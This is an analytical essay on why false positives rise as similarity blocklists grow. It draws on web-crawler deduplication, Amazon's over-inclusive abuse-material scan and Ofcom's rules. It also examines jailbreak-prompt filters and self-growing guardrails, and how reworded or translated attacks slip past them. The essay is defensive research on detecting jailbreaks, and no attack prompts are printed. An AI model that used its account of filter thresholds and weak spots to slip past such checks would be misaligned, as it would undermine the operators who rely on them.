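Search engines faced the problem of accidental matches at a much larger scale, with text. A crawler, the program that collects pages for a search engine, saves time and storage by skipping near-copies of pages it already has. A false match makes it skip a page it should have kept, along with the links on that page.

*Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) ties its settings to a collection size, which the published figures for PhotoDNA and NeuralHash do not. For 8 billion pages, it recommends 64-bit fingerprints and treats two pages as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differ in at most three bits. To compute a fingerprint, called a simhash, the program takes the words and phrases on the page, each with a weight, and hashes each one to 64 bits. For each of the 64 positions, it adds the weights of the words and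 phrases whose bit is 1 and subtracts the weights of those whose bit is 0. A positive total becomes a 1 in the fingerprint and a negative total becomes a 0, so pages that share most of their words get nearly the same fingerprint.

If fingerprints of unrelated pages were random, accidental matches would be rare even with 8 billion stored pages. Only 43,745 of the 2^64 possible fingerprints lie within three bits of a given one, so about one new page in 53,000 would match a stored page by accident.

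The measured precision was much lower than this suggests. Manku and colleagues drew equal numbers of pairs at each distance from one to ten bits and judged them by hand. With a limit of three bits, precision and recall were both about 75%, so about a quarter of the matched pairs in the sample were wrong. The fingerprints were unevenly distributed. All empty pages shared one, and there were clusters of error pages and of login pages from sites that used the same bulletin board software.

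*Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (Henzinger, 2006) tested two methods on 1.6 billion pages and found even lower precision. The first, shingling, compares samples of overlapping eight-word sequences, and human judges rated 38% of its matched pairs as correct. The second, a close relative of simhash, matched pages whose 384-bit fingerprints differed in at most 12 bits, and 50% of its pairs were correct. If the fingerprints were random, the expected number of accidental matches in the whole collection would be practically zero, but the method returned 1.63 billion pairs.

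Most of the errors were pairs of pages from the same site. Two pages of an online shop, for example, may share menus, legal notices and layout and differ only in the product on sale. For shingling, 86% of matched pairs from different sites were correct, compared with only 34% from the same site. In a large sample of shingling's matched pairs, 28% came from two databases, one of genetic sequences and one of historic places in Herefordshire. The judges rated every pair they checked from within either database as wrong.

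More bits would not fix this, because such pages have most of their text in common. Images in an abuse list may pose a similar problem if many of them share a setting, a pose or a watermark with harmless pictures. An effective length measured on one kind of material is therefore a poor guide to the effective length on another.

Henzinger's counts also allow a test of the simple formula. Shingling returned 1.83 billion pairs, and the judges rated 53% of their sample as wrong, which implies about 970 million false pairs, or an average of 1.2 false matches per page. If these fell on pages independently, about 70% of all pages would have at least one. Only 27.4 million pages, or 1.7%, had any match at all, right or wrong, and those pages had about 135 matches each. This concentration is the effect of susceptible queries described earlier, seen here in real data at full scale.

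Combining the two methods raised precision to 79%, at the cost of about a fifth of the recall.

### Amazon's scan of AI training data

In 2025 Amazon scanned data from the public web for known abuse material before using it to train AI models. It removed 1,098,047 suspected images and videos and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later found that 4,376 of them were abuse material and 99.60% were false positives, according to a letter from Amazon (2026) to the chairman of the US Senate's judiciary committee. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. The retracted reports make up nearly all of the 1.1 million Amazon reports mentioned earlier, so that total is poor evidence that AI is adding to the supply of such images.

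Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* quotes an Amazon spokesperson who said that the company intentionally used "an over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. This is sensible for cleaning training data, because losing a harmless picture from billions makes almost no difference. But Amazon also sent the matches to NCMEC as reports, including the false positives. NCMEC could not check them because the reports contained neither the file nor its hash, and it told Pfefferkorn in January 2026 that it had only just learned about the false positives. By contrast, reviewers at Amazon's photo storage service verify hash matches, and the service reported 21,437 images in the same year.

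The per-query false positive rate was still low. Amazon reports only that it scanned "billions" of items that year. If that means at least 2 billion, the filter wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 1,800 harmless items, or 0.055%. If it scanned 10 billion, the rate was about 0.011%. Confirmed abuse material made up at most about two items in a million, so false positives would have had to fall 250-fold for half the flags to be right.

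Amazon has not published the number of entries in the list, the threshold or the exact number of items scanned, so it is unknown how much of this was due to the list's length. If false positives grow linearly with the list, one a tenth as long would have produced about 110,000 instead of 1.1 million. But if most of them came from a small group of susceptible images, as with the web pages, the shorter list might have produced nearly as many. Amazon says it has since added filters that substantially reduce the false positive rate, but gives no new figure.

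### What Ofcom requires services to consider

Ofcom's current rules on intimate images set no maximum error rate. The regulator issued them on 9 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published draft consolidated illegal content codes of practice*. A service that uses perceptual hashing should configure it to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". In the text that Ofcom laid before Parliament, services have to consider the share of false positives, how much intimate image abuse they are likely to have, and how well their other checks catch wrong matches. They should record in writing how they struck the balance, what information they considered, and what they did after each six-monthly review.

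Services do not have to consider the length of the list. The share of false positives is a poor substitute, because it can stay the same while a longer list flags more harmless uploads. A written record that included the number of entries, the threshold and the number of items scanned would show the increase. It would also allow the calculation that Amazon's figures do not.

The rules guard against some errors from new entries. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the service should review the upload instead of relying on the match. After that, it may take down later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the technology. If a service changes its perceptual-hash configuration, for example by moving the threshold, it has to review a first match for each unverified hash again. A correct first match shows that the entry belongs on the list, but later matches to it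 can still be wrong.

A service that tightens its matching threshold as its blocklist grows will also miss more true matches, and it can't measure how many by reviewing only the content it flagged. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) therefore says that quality checks are likely to need human review of unflagged content, found through user reports, complaints or sampling.

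Ofcom's stronger rules on child sexual abuse material, set out in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), extend hash matching to more services, including pornography services (IWF, *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*). Adding services does not lengthen the list, so the per-query rate for a given kind of upload stays the same. But it changes which uploads are checked, and there is little evidence on false matches for legal pornography. The upper limit from Apple's 500,000 adult images, 6 in a million, would mean 60 false matches in every 10 million uploads, but the length of the list behind that figure is unknown.

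## What happens when a list of attack prompts grows?

Alanova and colleagues directly measured the effect of list length, which researchers on faces and images have mostly had to calculate. They cut their list of 13,811 jailbreaks to three quarters, a half and a quarter of its length, and ran test prompts against each version. This appears to be the only published experiment of its kind.

### One list at four lengths

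These are the results for English prompts, and for the same prompts after the translation model M2M100 had put them into Russian:

| Entries | English: false positives | English: recall | Russian: false positives | Russian: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 3,450 (25%) | 63.2% | 94.8% | 23.2% | 64.5% |
| about 6,910 (50%) | 71.0% | 96.4% | 30.5% | 72.0% |
| about 10,360 (75%) | 73.7% | 97.1% | 35.1% | 75.7% |
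| 13,811 (100%) | 80.1% | 98.1% | 43.9% | 81.6% |

No service could use a filter with these false positive rates, which are so high because the threshold was very loose. Alanova and colleagues don't state the threshold for this test, but the results fit 0.66, the value they chose for all languages. With the full list, the filter wrongly blocked 29.5% of the Russian prompts at 0.675 and 34.5% at 0.67, so it should block about 44% at 0.66. Keeping false positives near 1% on the English prompts required a threshold of about 0.79, at which the filter caught only a quarter of the attacks.

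If the comparisons were independent, quadrupling the list would raise the chance of passing to the fourth power. For Russian that is 0.768⁴, or 35%, so the false positive rate should have risen from 23% to 65%, but it rose only to 44%. For English the formula gives 98%, but the measured rate was 80%. Alanova and colleagues don't calculate growth exponents, but their rates imply 0.57 for this Russian version and 0.35 for English. The other five translated versions, in Russian, Chinese and Arabic, fall between 0.47 and 0.51.

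They repeated the test on three other collections of prompts. The table gives the English results, with the formula's prediction and the exponent calculated from the published rates. The last column shows the recall of the full list when the threshold allows 1% false positives.

| Test prompts | False positives, quarter of list | False positives, full list | Formula's prediction | Growth exponent | Recall at 1% false positives |
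|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the blocklist | 63.2% | 80.1% | 98% | 0.35 | 25.6% |
| Another prompt-injection collection | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 0.68 | 91.9% |
| JailbreakBench | 28% | 55% | 73% | 0.64 | 23.0% |
| NVIDIA's Aegis collection | 5.5% | 11.8% | 20% | 0.58 | 3.3% |

The second row is closest to how a real service would run. At an exponent of 0.68, a list ten times as long would wrongly block almost five times as many harmless prompts. But nobody has repeated the experiment with the threshold set for 1% on each collection, and doing so could give a different exponent.

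In most translated versions of the second collection, false positives drop sharply between three quarters of the list and the full list, which is impossible if the threshold stayed the same and the shorter list was part of the longer one. The full-list figures match a stricter threshold of 0.70, so they can't be used to measure the effect of a growing list.

In the main table, the last quarter of the list added more false positives than the third in all seven language versions. In Russian, the second quarter added 7.3 percentage points, the third 4.6 and the last 8.8. If the shorter lists are random samples, each further quarter should on average add fewer false positives than the one before, because the filter already blocks more of the prompts that the new entries resemble. A group of entries that match unusually many prompts may have been missing from the 75% sample, or a setting may have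 changed between runs. Measured only from a quarter to three quarters of the list, the exponents are lower, at 0.45 for Russian and 0.26 for English.

### Uneven prompts or redundant entries?

If false positives grow more slowly than the formula predicts, it could mean that some harmless prompts are much easier to match than others, or that many entries are rewordings of the same attack. Both explanations are plausible here. Alanova and colleagues removed duplicates when they built the list, but a jailbreak template with a few words changed would have stayed in. They also describe the attacks in their first two collections as fairly uniform.

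Their table is consistent with both explanations, because the false positive rate for a random quarter of the list depends only on how many entries each harmless prompt matches in the full list. A prompt that matches one entry has a 25% chance of matching something in the quarter, and a prompt that matches ten has a 94% chance, whether those ten are versions of one jailbreak or unrelated attacks. To distinguish between the explanations, a developer would have to check whether the entries each blocked prompt matched resemble one another.

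If the list is redundant, the developer can delete the surplus entries with little loss of recall, but adding attacks unlike those already listed would raise false positives faster than the measured exponent suggests. If the prompts are uneven, pruning the list helps less, and longer lists will mostly keep blocking the same people.

On the first collection, adding entries to the list seems to have done no more than loosening the threshold would. For Chinese prompts translated by Google, a quarter of the list caught 74.4% of attacks and wrongly blocked 32.0% of harmless prompts. Judging by the nearest measured thresholds, the full list would give almost the same rates at about 0.683. On the second collection, the longer list was a real improvement. Half of it caught 89.1% of English attacks with 1.2% false positives, while the full list at a slightly stricter threshold caught 91.9% with 1.0%.

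### Why harmless prompts lie so close to attacks

A prompt filter has to recognize an attack that somebody has reworded, translated or applied to a different request, whereas a perceptual hash has to recognize an altered copy of one picture. The filter's threshold therefore has to be loose enough to include prompts that merely share a subject or a style with an entry, and many of these are harmless. For example, a request to explain how phishing emails fool people will probably lie close to a request to write a phishing email.

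*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states the underlying problem precisely for semantic caches, which reuse stored answers for similar questions. A threshold can separate a right match from a wrong one only if the right match scores higher. In a safety filter, if a harmless prompt scores higher against a blocklist entry than a real attack does, every threshold that catches the attack through that entry also blocks the harmless prompt. Such pairs are common because adding a condition to a question can completely change the answer while barely changing the embedding.

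How much this harms the filter's performance depends on the attacks and on the harmless prompts. With 1% false positives allowed, the filter of Alanova and colleagues caught 92% of English attacks in the second collection, where attacks follow familiar templates, but only 3% in Aegis, which covers many kinds of unsafe content. After translation, it caught between 79% and 88% in the second collection and less than 7% in Aegis. The threshold needed for 1% false positives was 0.68 on the second collection and about 0.8 on the other three. A developer who tuned the filter on one kind of harmless traffic could therefore badly misjudge its false positive rate on another, even before the list grew.

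*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that combines a store of about 2,400 jailbreak prompts with summaries of attack methods. The filter wrongly flagged 16 of 1,000 harmless prompts. One of the 16 asked the model to play a software engineer and suggest a debugging exercise for interns. The closest entry told the model to act as a "Coding Mentor". Another asked for a one-day itinerary in Rome, and the closest entry was a template for planning a trip within a budget.

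Chang and colleagues attribute these errors to cautious matching against old jailbreaks. But the excerpts they print from the two entries contain nothing that looks like an attack. The entries come from a public collection of jailbreaks gathered online, and they may not belong there. If so, the errors come from mistakes in the list rather than accidental resemblances, and a stricter threshold would be the wrong remedy.

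### Hubs

A few entries can cause a large share of the false positives if they are hubs, which are vectors that are among the nearest neighbors of unusually many others in a set. Radovanović and colleagues showed in 2010 that hubs occur in many kinds of data, and other researchers have since found them in word and text embeddings, according to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025).

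*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) explains that hubs arise partly because a point near the center of a dataset is closer than average to all the other points. Text embeddings also tend to crowd into narrow regions of the embedding space (evidence reviewed in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, 2026), so even unrelated texts can have fairly high similarities.

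The effect can be extreme. *HypRAG* (2026) searched 100,000 web passages with 6,980 queries and kept the ten nearest passages for each query. With one method of condensing a passage into a vector, 97% of the passages never appeared in any result. At least 30% had to be left out, because there were only 69,800 places to fill, but about 2,550 passages filled all of them, an average of 27 places each. Another method spread the results much more evenly, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the embedding model.

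An entry that is nearest to many harmless prompts blocks only those whose similarity to it reaches the threshold. At a loose threshold, the similarity often will. One such hub could then raise the false positive rate more than a thousand ordinary entries would, while a second hub beside it would add little because it would catch the same prompts. False positives would grow in jumps, and the rate measured on a random sample of the list would depend on whether the sample included the hub. This might explain the jump in the last quarter of Alanova and colleagues' list, although none of these studies looked for hubs on a blocklist.

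### Filters that add every attack they miss

Lists of attack prompts grow because attackers keep changing their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that a classifier trained once, on a month of data, eventually stopped working. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach to similarity filters, which is to keep adding newly discovered attacks and to adjust the threshold to an acceptable false positive rate. The paper mentions that a large database slows searches, but it doesn't connect the database's size with false positives.

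Some recent filters add new attack examples to their own lists. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) describes one that defends against sponge attacks, which are prompts that make a model waste computing power. Its list starts with 15 examples of each of four attack types. When an attack gets through and the model produces far too much text, an agent isolates the part of the prompt responsible and adds it to the list.

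Sivaroopan and colleagues set the similarity threshold once, at 0.6, after a test on 100 prompts in which no harmless prompt reached it. This is weak evidence of a low false positive rate, even for the starting list. If all 100 prompts had been harmless, zero false positives would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% with the first 60 entries. With 6,000 entries, it would be 9.5% if the comparisons were independent. At the exponent of 0.57 from the Russian prompts, it would be about 1.4%, which is still 14 times the starting rate.

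They suggest automatically lowering the threshold as the store grows, so that the first stage catches more attacks before the slower stages run, but they leave this to future work. They warn that it would need close monitoring of false positives. Lowering the threshold would add to the false positives that the growth itself causes. They also suggest storing only attacks that differ enough from existing entries, though their reason is speed and memory.

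GuardrailAgent grows in two ways. It periodically collects jailbreaks from public datasets, and it stores any prompt that passed the first check but led to an answer that a second check flagged. With the second method, the detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attacks, starting from an empty store. Chang and colleagues plot detection at 30 points as the filter collects prompts and papers, but they give the false positive rate only for the finished version and don't describe resetting the threshold. They could have run their 1,000 harmless prompts at each of the 30 points to show how the false positive rate changes as the filter grows, a curve this field lacks.

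The feedback loop can also add harmless prompts to the list, because it runs without human review. If the second check wrongly flags a harmless answer, the prompt that produced it becomes an entry. The filter will then block similar prompts at the first stage, before the second check can run.

Other designs depend less on a fixed threshold. The filter in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) stores harmless prompts as well as attacks and first classifies a query by which group it is closer to. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a memory of written rules about types of attack. Such a memory should grow more slowly than a store of individual prompts.

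A developer can also use the stored examples to train a classifier. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, compared classifiers with nearest-neighbor labeling on about 17,000 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks. Labeling each query by its nearest stored example, harmful or harmless, gave 3.1% false positives and missed 12% of attacks. Their best classifier gave 0.9% false positives but missed 22% of attacks. Unlike a new blocklist entry, a new training example can also lower the false positive rate.

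### Random text in a search index

The longest lists of text that anyone has tested this way come from search engines. *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) studies dense retrieval, which finds passages by comparing their embeddings with the query's. A false positive in this setting is an irrelevant passage that scores higher than the right one, so the right passage's score acts as a threshold that differs from query to query.

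They start from the binomial formula and use geometry to estimate p, the chance that a random passage ranks above the right one. If vectors were spread evenly over a sphere, p would be the share of the sphere's surface that lies closer to the query than the right passage does. This share shrinks as the number of dimensions rises, so larger embeddings should produce fewer false positives.

To test this, Reimers and Gurevych took 6,980 real search queries and hid the right passages among strings of random letters. Random strings are useful here because none of them can be a correct answer that nobody has labeled. These are the shares of queries for which at least one random string beat the right passage, for the better-trained of their two sets of models:

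| Random strings in the index | 128 dimensions | 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| 10 million | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 million | 8.1% | 7.0% |

Keyword search made no such errors at any size.

The measured error rates were far higher than the geometric estimate, but they grew much more slowly than the binomial formula predicted. According to the formula, making the index a thousand times longer should have raised the rate from 2.1% to nearly 100%, but it rose only to 7.0%, a growth exponent of about 0.18. Both discrepancies probably have the same cause. A map of the embeddings shows that the random strings crowd together in a region that overlaps part of the area where real queries lie. A random string becomes the nearest match for a query inside the overlap while the index is still small, but this may never happen for a query far from the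 overlap, however many strings the index holds.

Six times as many dimensions reduced the errors by only about an eighth at the largest size, because the models use only a small part of the available space.

Entries that resembled real text caused many more errors. Reimers and Gurevych also tested DPR, a retrieval system that gives every passage a title. With 100 million random passages under random titles, a wrong passage came first for 0.5% of questions. When similar random passages had real Wikipedia titles, the figure was 12.1%. This suggests that a thousand blocklist entries written like ordinary requests could cause more false positives than a million strange ones.

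With real passages added instead of random ones, the average of 1/rank for the right passage, counting only the top ten results, fell from 0.91 with 10,000 passages to 0.29 with 8.8 million. Some of that drop isn't error, because some of the added passages also answer the question. Reimers and Gurevych conclude that results from a small index do not carry over to a large one.

### Wrong answers from a growing cache

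A semantic cache reuses stored answers so that it makes fewer calls to a language model. Its list grows with use, because each question it can't answer may become a new entry. A false positive here is a reused answer that is wrong. *MVR-cache* (2026) counts these errors per incoming prompt, so its error rate is per query, like a filter's.

The usual design has one fixed threshold. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested such thresholds on five streams of questions, with limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on the share of wrong answers. Thresholds of 0.97 and 0.98 each stayed within the limit in nine of the 15 cases, and 0.99 did so in ten. In the worst cases, the share of wrong answers was about 10, 8 and 5 times the limit, respectively. These thresholds failed on some traffic even though they are far stricter than the jailbreak filter's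 0.66. According to *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), the scores of right and wrong matches overlap heavily, and the best threshold varies widely from one cached entry to another.

Choosing the threshold from data helped only while later data resembled the data used to choose it. Cui and colleagues calibrated a threshold on the first 10% of each stream and then kept it fixed. The error rate stayed within the limit in 12 of 15 cases, even though the cache kept growing. But on a stream that presented its topics one after another, the error rate ended at 11 to 13 times the 1% limit. The change of topic seems to have raised the error rate more than the cache's growth did.

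That is only mildly reassuring for blocklists, because a growing cache also gains more right answers, and one of them may be closer to the new question than any wrong one. A harmless prompt has no right match on a blocklist, so each new entry can only increase the risk that the filter blocks it.

vCache, which Schroeder and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns a separate rule for each entry. It records whether past matches to the entry were right, fits a curve that relates similarity to the chance of being right, and reuses the answer only where that chance is high enough. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, it kept within the limit in 14 of 15 cases and exceeded it by 43% at worst. The price was caution. An entry answers nothing until it has at least four recorded outcomes, and on the three shuffled streams between 33% and 64% of questions met an entry with fewer. *Many Steps into One*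 (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a cache built on the same principle. With its safety margin it answered only 6% to 26% of questions, and without the margin it answered about 85% but less accurately.

The outcomes also have to be reliable. vCache counts a stored answer as right if it matches what the language model would generate now. In *Many Steps into One*, 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong when compared with reference answers, because the model was often wrong. A self-growing blocklist that relies on another model's judgment has the same weakness.

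Cui and colleagues' own cache, Surplus, was the only one to stay within the limit in all 15 cases. It pools the outcomes of entries that are paraphrases of one another, so a new entry can use the outcomes of earlier ones. It also sends the language model a random share of the questions it could have answered itself, and checks whether the stored answers would have been right. If too many were wrong, it becomes stricter. On the shuffled streams, it reused 40% more answers than vCache.

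A prompt filter could adapt the random checks by having people review a sample of blocked prompts. Rules for single entries are harder to transfer. A cache can ignore a new entry until it has recorded four outcomes, because waiting only adds a few calls to the model. But an operator adds an attack to a blocklist to stop it immediately, before anyone knows which harmless prompts the entry will match.

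## Can scores be calibrated so that one threshold survives list growth?

Before adding an entry to the live blocklist, an operator can estimate how many harmless prompts it will match by comparing it with a stored collection of them. The operator can then give the entry its own threshold, rescale its scores so that one threshold suits every entry, compare prompts with harmless examples as well as forbidden ones, or reset the threshold for the whole list. Each of these methods can keep the false positive rate down as the list grows, but each has drawbacks.

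### A separate threshold for each entry

Let α be the error budget, the highest per-query false positive rate the operator will accept. Give entry j a share α_j of it, and set that entry's threshold so that only a fraction α_j of benign queries reach it. By the union bound,

per-query false positive rate ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_N

so the budget holds as long as the shares add up to no more than α. Giving every entry α/N is the Bonferroni correction.

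Suppose benign similarities to entry A are normal with mean 0.30, and those to entry B, a hub, are normal with mean 0.45. Both have a standard deviation of 0.08, and the false-positive budget for the pair is 0.02%. If they split the budget equally, A's threshold is 0.60 and B's is 0.75. A common threshold would have to be 0.73, and B would cause almost all the false positives. A would then miss every reworded attack that scored between 0.60 and 0.73, while B's threshold would fall by only 0.02.

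The operator can also divide the budget unequally, for instance by giving more to attacks in current use, but this changes the thresholds only slightly. If A gets nine-tenths of the budget, its threshold drops from 0.60 to 0.59 and B's rises from 0.75 to 0.78. When scores have thin tails like these, knowing each entry's own distribution matters much more than choosing how to divide the budget.

With equal shares, every addition raises all the existing thresholds. To keep old thresholds fixed, an operator can give the jth entry a share of α/(j(j + 1)). These shares add up to α(1 − 1/(N + 1)), which stays below α however long the list grows. The drawback is that newer entries get smaller shares and need higher thresholds. With a budget of 0.1%, the 10,000th entry gets a share of about one in 100 billion, so its threshold must be 6.7 standard deviations above its benign mean, compared with 5.2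 if 10,000 entries shared equally. This is a problem for a list of attack prompts, where the newest entries are often the most important.

The main weakness is that 10,000 benign queries are too few to measure each entry's equal share of the false-positive rate, one in ten million, so the operator has to extrapolate each entry's tail from a few high scores. Semantic caches show how much this lack of data can reduce performance. Cui and colleagues used hindsight to find the best threshold for every cache entry. At the same limit on errors, a cache with these thresholds reused at least four times as many answers as vCache, which has to learn its rule for each entry. On the three shuffled streams, vCache made only 12% to 55% of the errors it was allowed.

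*Data-specific Adaptive Threshold for Face Recognition and Authentication* (Chou, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sets thresholds from the list itself, so it needs no separate benign collection. Each enrolled face's threshold is its highest similarity to any enrolled face of another person, and the system updates all thresholds at every enrollment. In the main test, 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people arrived one at a time, and the system had to recognize each person or reject them as new before adding the photograph. It was right 76% of the time, compared with 54% for a fixed threshold chosen on pairs of photographs. Because 43% of the photographs showed somebody new, a system that wrongly recognized almost every newcomer would also score roughly 54%. On two other collections, where newcomers were much rarer, the gain was only three to four percentage points.

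This rule stops false positives from rising with the list, but their rate is still too high for a safety filter. If each of N enrolled people has one photograph and a stranger comes from the same population, the stranger has a 1 in N chance of being closer to a given entry than the other N − 1 entries are, so on average one entry would accept each stranger. The system checks only the stranger's nearest entry, so it makes a false match when the two are each other's nearest neighbors. For points scattered evenly in space, this happens with a probability between one half and two thirds at any list length. A blocklist would also have to group near-duplicates first, as Chou and colleagues did with photographs of the same person, because two copies of one jailbreak would otherwise raise each other's thresholds close to 1.

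### Measuring scores against a cohort

Speaker recognition, which identifies people by voice, has long dealt with entries that match too easily. The usual remedy is score normalization, which compares a score with the scores of a cohort, a reference set of other recordings. *Privacy-Preserving Speaker Recognition with Cohort Score Normalisation* (2019) gives the basic formula:

s′ = (s − μ) / σ

Z-norm computes μ and σ, the mean and standard deviation, from the enrolled voice's scores against the cohort, while T-norm computes them from the new recording's scores. S-norm averages the two normalized scores. Adaptive S-norm (AS-norm) also averages them, but computes each from only the K cohort members closest to the enrolled voice or the new recording, because cohort scores rarely follow a normal distribution and the closest members' scores are more informative about the upper tail.

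A prompt with a similarity of 0.70 to entry A from the earlier example has a Z-norm score of (0.70 − 0.30)/0.08 = 5.0. The same similarity to the hub, B, gives only 3.1. If the prompt's similarities to a cohort of attack-like texts have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.08, its T-norm score is 2.5 for either entry. S-norm then gives 3.75 for A and 2.8 for B.

A Z-norm threshold of 4 is the same as separate thresholds of 0.62 for A and 0.77 for B. Z-norm therefore sets each entry's threshold from just two numbers, assuming that all entries have tails of the same shape. Unlike per-entry thresholds, T-norm can raise the threshold for susceptible queries, which resemble a large part of the list.

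Even with normalized scores, the threshold has to rise as the list grows, because the filter takes the largest of N scores.

The choice of cohort can also ruin the method. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, tested it on Korean meetings with 53 enrolled speakers. They compared an outside cohort of 2,170 short recordings with a cohort made up of the other enrolled speakers. The table shows the share of enrolled speakers' segments that the system attributed correctly when it accepted 1% of segments from strangers:

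| Normalization | Outside cohort | Other enrolled speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Z-norm | 85.3% | 41.7% |
| T-norm | 85.4% | 47.8% |
| S-norm | 85.4% | 46.3% |
| AS-norm | 82.8% | 77.4% |

Heo and colleagues trace the collapse to people enrolled from the same meeting. Their recordings share a room and a microphone, so the recordings resemble one another and these speakers get a high μ, even though strangers don't match them especially often. Z-norm then subtracts too much from their scores, and the system rejects their genuine speech. Speakers enrolled separately get a low μ, so the false alarms are matches to them.

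A blocklist would have the same problem if its own entries served as the cohort. A hundred variants of one jailbreak template would get high means from each other, and the filter would miss new variants of that template. Benign queries are a safer cohort for Z-norm, provided they resemble the real traffic. On a synthetic test set built from audiobooks, even the outside cohort reduced accuracy from 87.9% to between 80% and 83%. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) similarly found that S-norm and AS-norm worked well on speech like the training data but were badly calibrated on unfamiliar conditions. Its best K was 900 on one group of recordings and 6,000, the whole cohort, when a second group was included. *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (2026) tries to make AS-norm more robust by giving less weight to unreliable cohort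 members.

Heo and colleagues' own method uses a segment's scores against all the other enrolled speakers. It subtracts one penalty if those scores are widely spread and another if their pattern differs from that of the claimed speaker's enrollment recordings. Without any cohort, it raised accuracy from 81.6% to 85.3% on the meetings and from 87.9% to 91.1% on the audiobooks. Accuracy fell slightly with ten enrolled speakers but rose by three to four points with 75 or more. However, the stored patterns have one value for every enrolled speaker, so adding or removing a speaker requires recomputing them.

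### The Extreme Value Machine

The Extreme Value Machine replaces Z-norm's mean and standard deviation with a model of each entry's tail. Günther and colleagues applied it to faces. For each stored face, they measured the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) to training faces of other people, multiplied the distances by 0.7, and fitted a Weibull distribution to the 500 smallest. A query at distance d from the entry then gets the score

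Ψ = exp(−(d/λ)^κ)

where λ and κ are the fitted scale and shape. Ψ is 1 at the entry itself and falls toward 0 with distance, faster for an entry with close neighbors.

For example, suppose two entries both have κ = 5, but λ is 0.30 for the crowded entry and 0.50 for the isolated one. A query at distance 0.30 from both gets a Ψ of 0.37 for the crowded entry and 0.93 for the isolated one. A cutoff of 0.5 rejects the match to the crowded entry and accepts the match to the isolated one, although the raw distances are equal.

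Günther and colleagues tested how well a system could recognize 602 enrolled people and reject strangers. The Extreme Value Machine beat raw cosine similarity at almost every false positive rate, but at a 1% rate it identified only about 60% of the enrolled people. The test dates from 2017 and used an old face network, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the 60% figure. The researchers did not compare the Extreme Value Machine with Z-norm, and they chose its settings on the test data, though other settings gave similar results.

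Ψ describes the surroundings of one entry. It is not the probability that a match is right, though it is easy to misread as one, and its formula does not include the list size N. If the reference faces stay the same while the list grows, false positives rise just as they do with raw similarities.

### What a stable tail costs

Some face search algorithms keep their false positive rate constant as the gallery grows. According to NIST, they do so by stabilizing the upper tail of strangers' scores, which also reduces differences between demographic groups. NIST's note does not describe the vendors' methods or how much they reduce recall.

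A simple rule shows how such an algorithm could work. Suppose it reports a match only if the best score beats the runner-up by at least g. If strangers' scores are independent and have an exponential tail, e^(−λs), then for a person who is not enrolled

P(gap ≥ g) = e^(−λg)

at any gallery size. For a 0.1% false positive rate, g is 6.9/λ, whether the gallery holds a thousand people or a million.

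Recall falls for the same reason as before. A true match now has to beat the best-scoring stranger by g, and that stranger's score rises by about 2.3/λ with each tenfold growth of the gallery. An operator would have to raise an ordinary threshold by the same amount. The algorithm makes the adjustment automatically, and separately for each query, but a true match still needs a higher score. The loss may be small if true matches score far above strangers. In NIST's airport test, some algorithms lost little recall when the gallery grew a hundredfold.

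A gap rule also requires related entries to be grouped. If a blocklist contains two ungrouped copies of a forbidden picture, an upload of that picture matches both almost equally well, so the gap is close to zero and the filter lets the picture through.

### Adding harmless examples

A filter can also store benign examples and ask which side a query is closer to. One such score is the ratio

R(x) = distance to the nearest blocked entry / distance to the nearest benign example

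and the filter blocks x when R(x) is below a cutoff, say 0.8. A prompt at distance 0.30 from a blocked entry and 0.32 from a benign example has a ratio of 0.94 and passes. A prompt at the same distance from the blocked entry but 0.50 from the nearest benign example has a ratio of 0.60, so the filter blocks it.

If only the blocklist grows, nearest distances to it shrink roughly as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of blocked entries and d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. With d = 10, a blocklist ten times longer brings the nearest blocked entry about 21% closer. The first prompt's ratio falls from 0.94 to 0.74, and the filter blocks it, although neither the prompt nor the cutoff has changed. If both sides grew tenfold, the ratio would stay about the same.

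Voting has the same problem. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, introduced a guardrail that needs no training and compares a prompt with stored examples inside the language model. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, describes its standard setup as 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples, of which the 13 nearest vote. If y is 1 for a rejected example and 0 for an allowed one, and each vote has the weight w = 1/distance, the score is

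s(x) = Σ w·y / Σ w

(kNNGuard computes this from several layers of the model and from a separate sentence embedding, and combines the results.)

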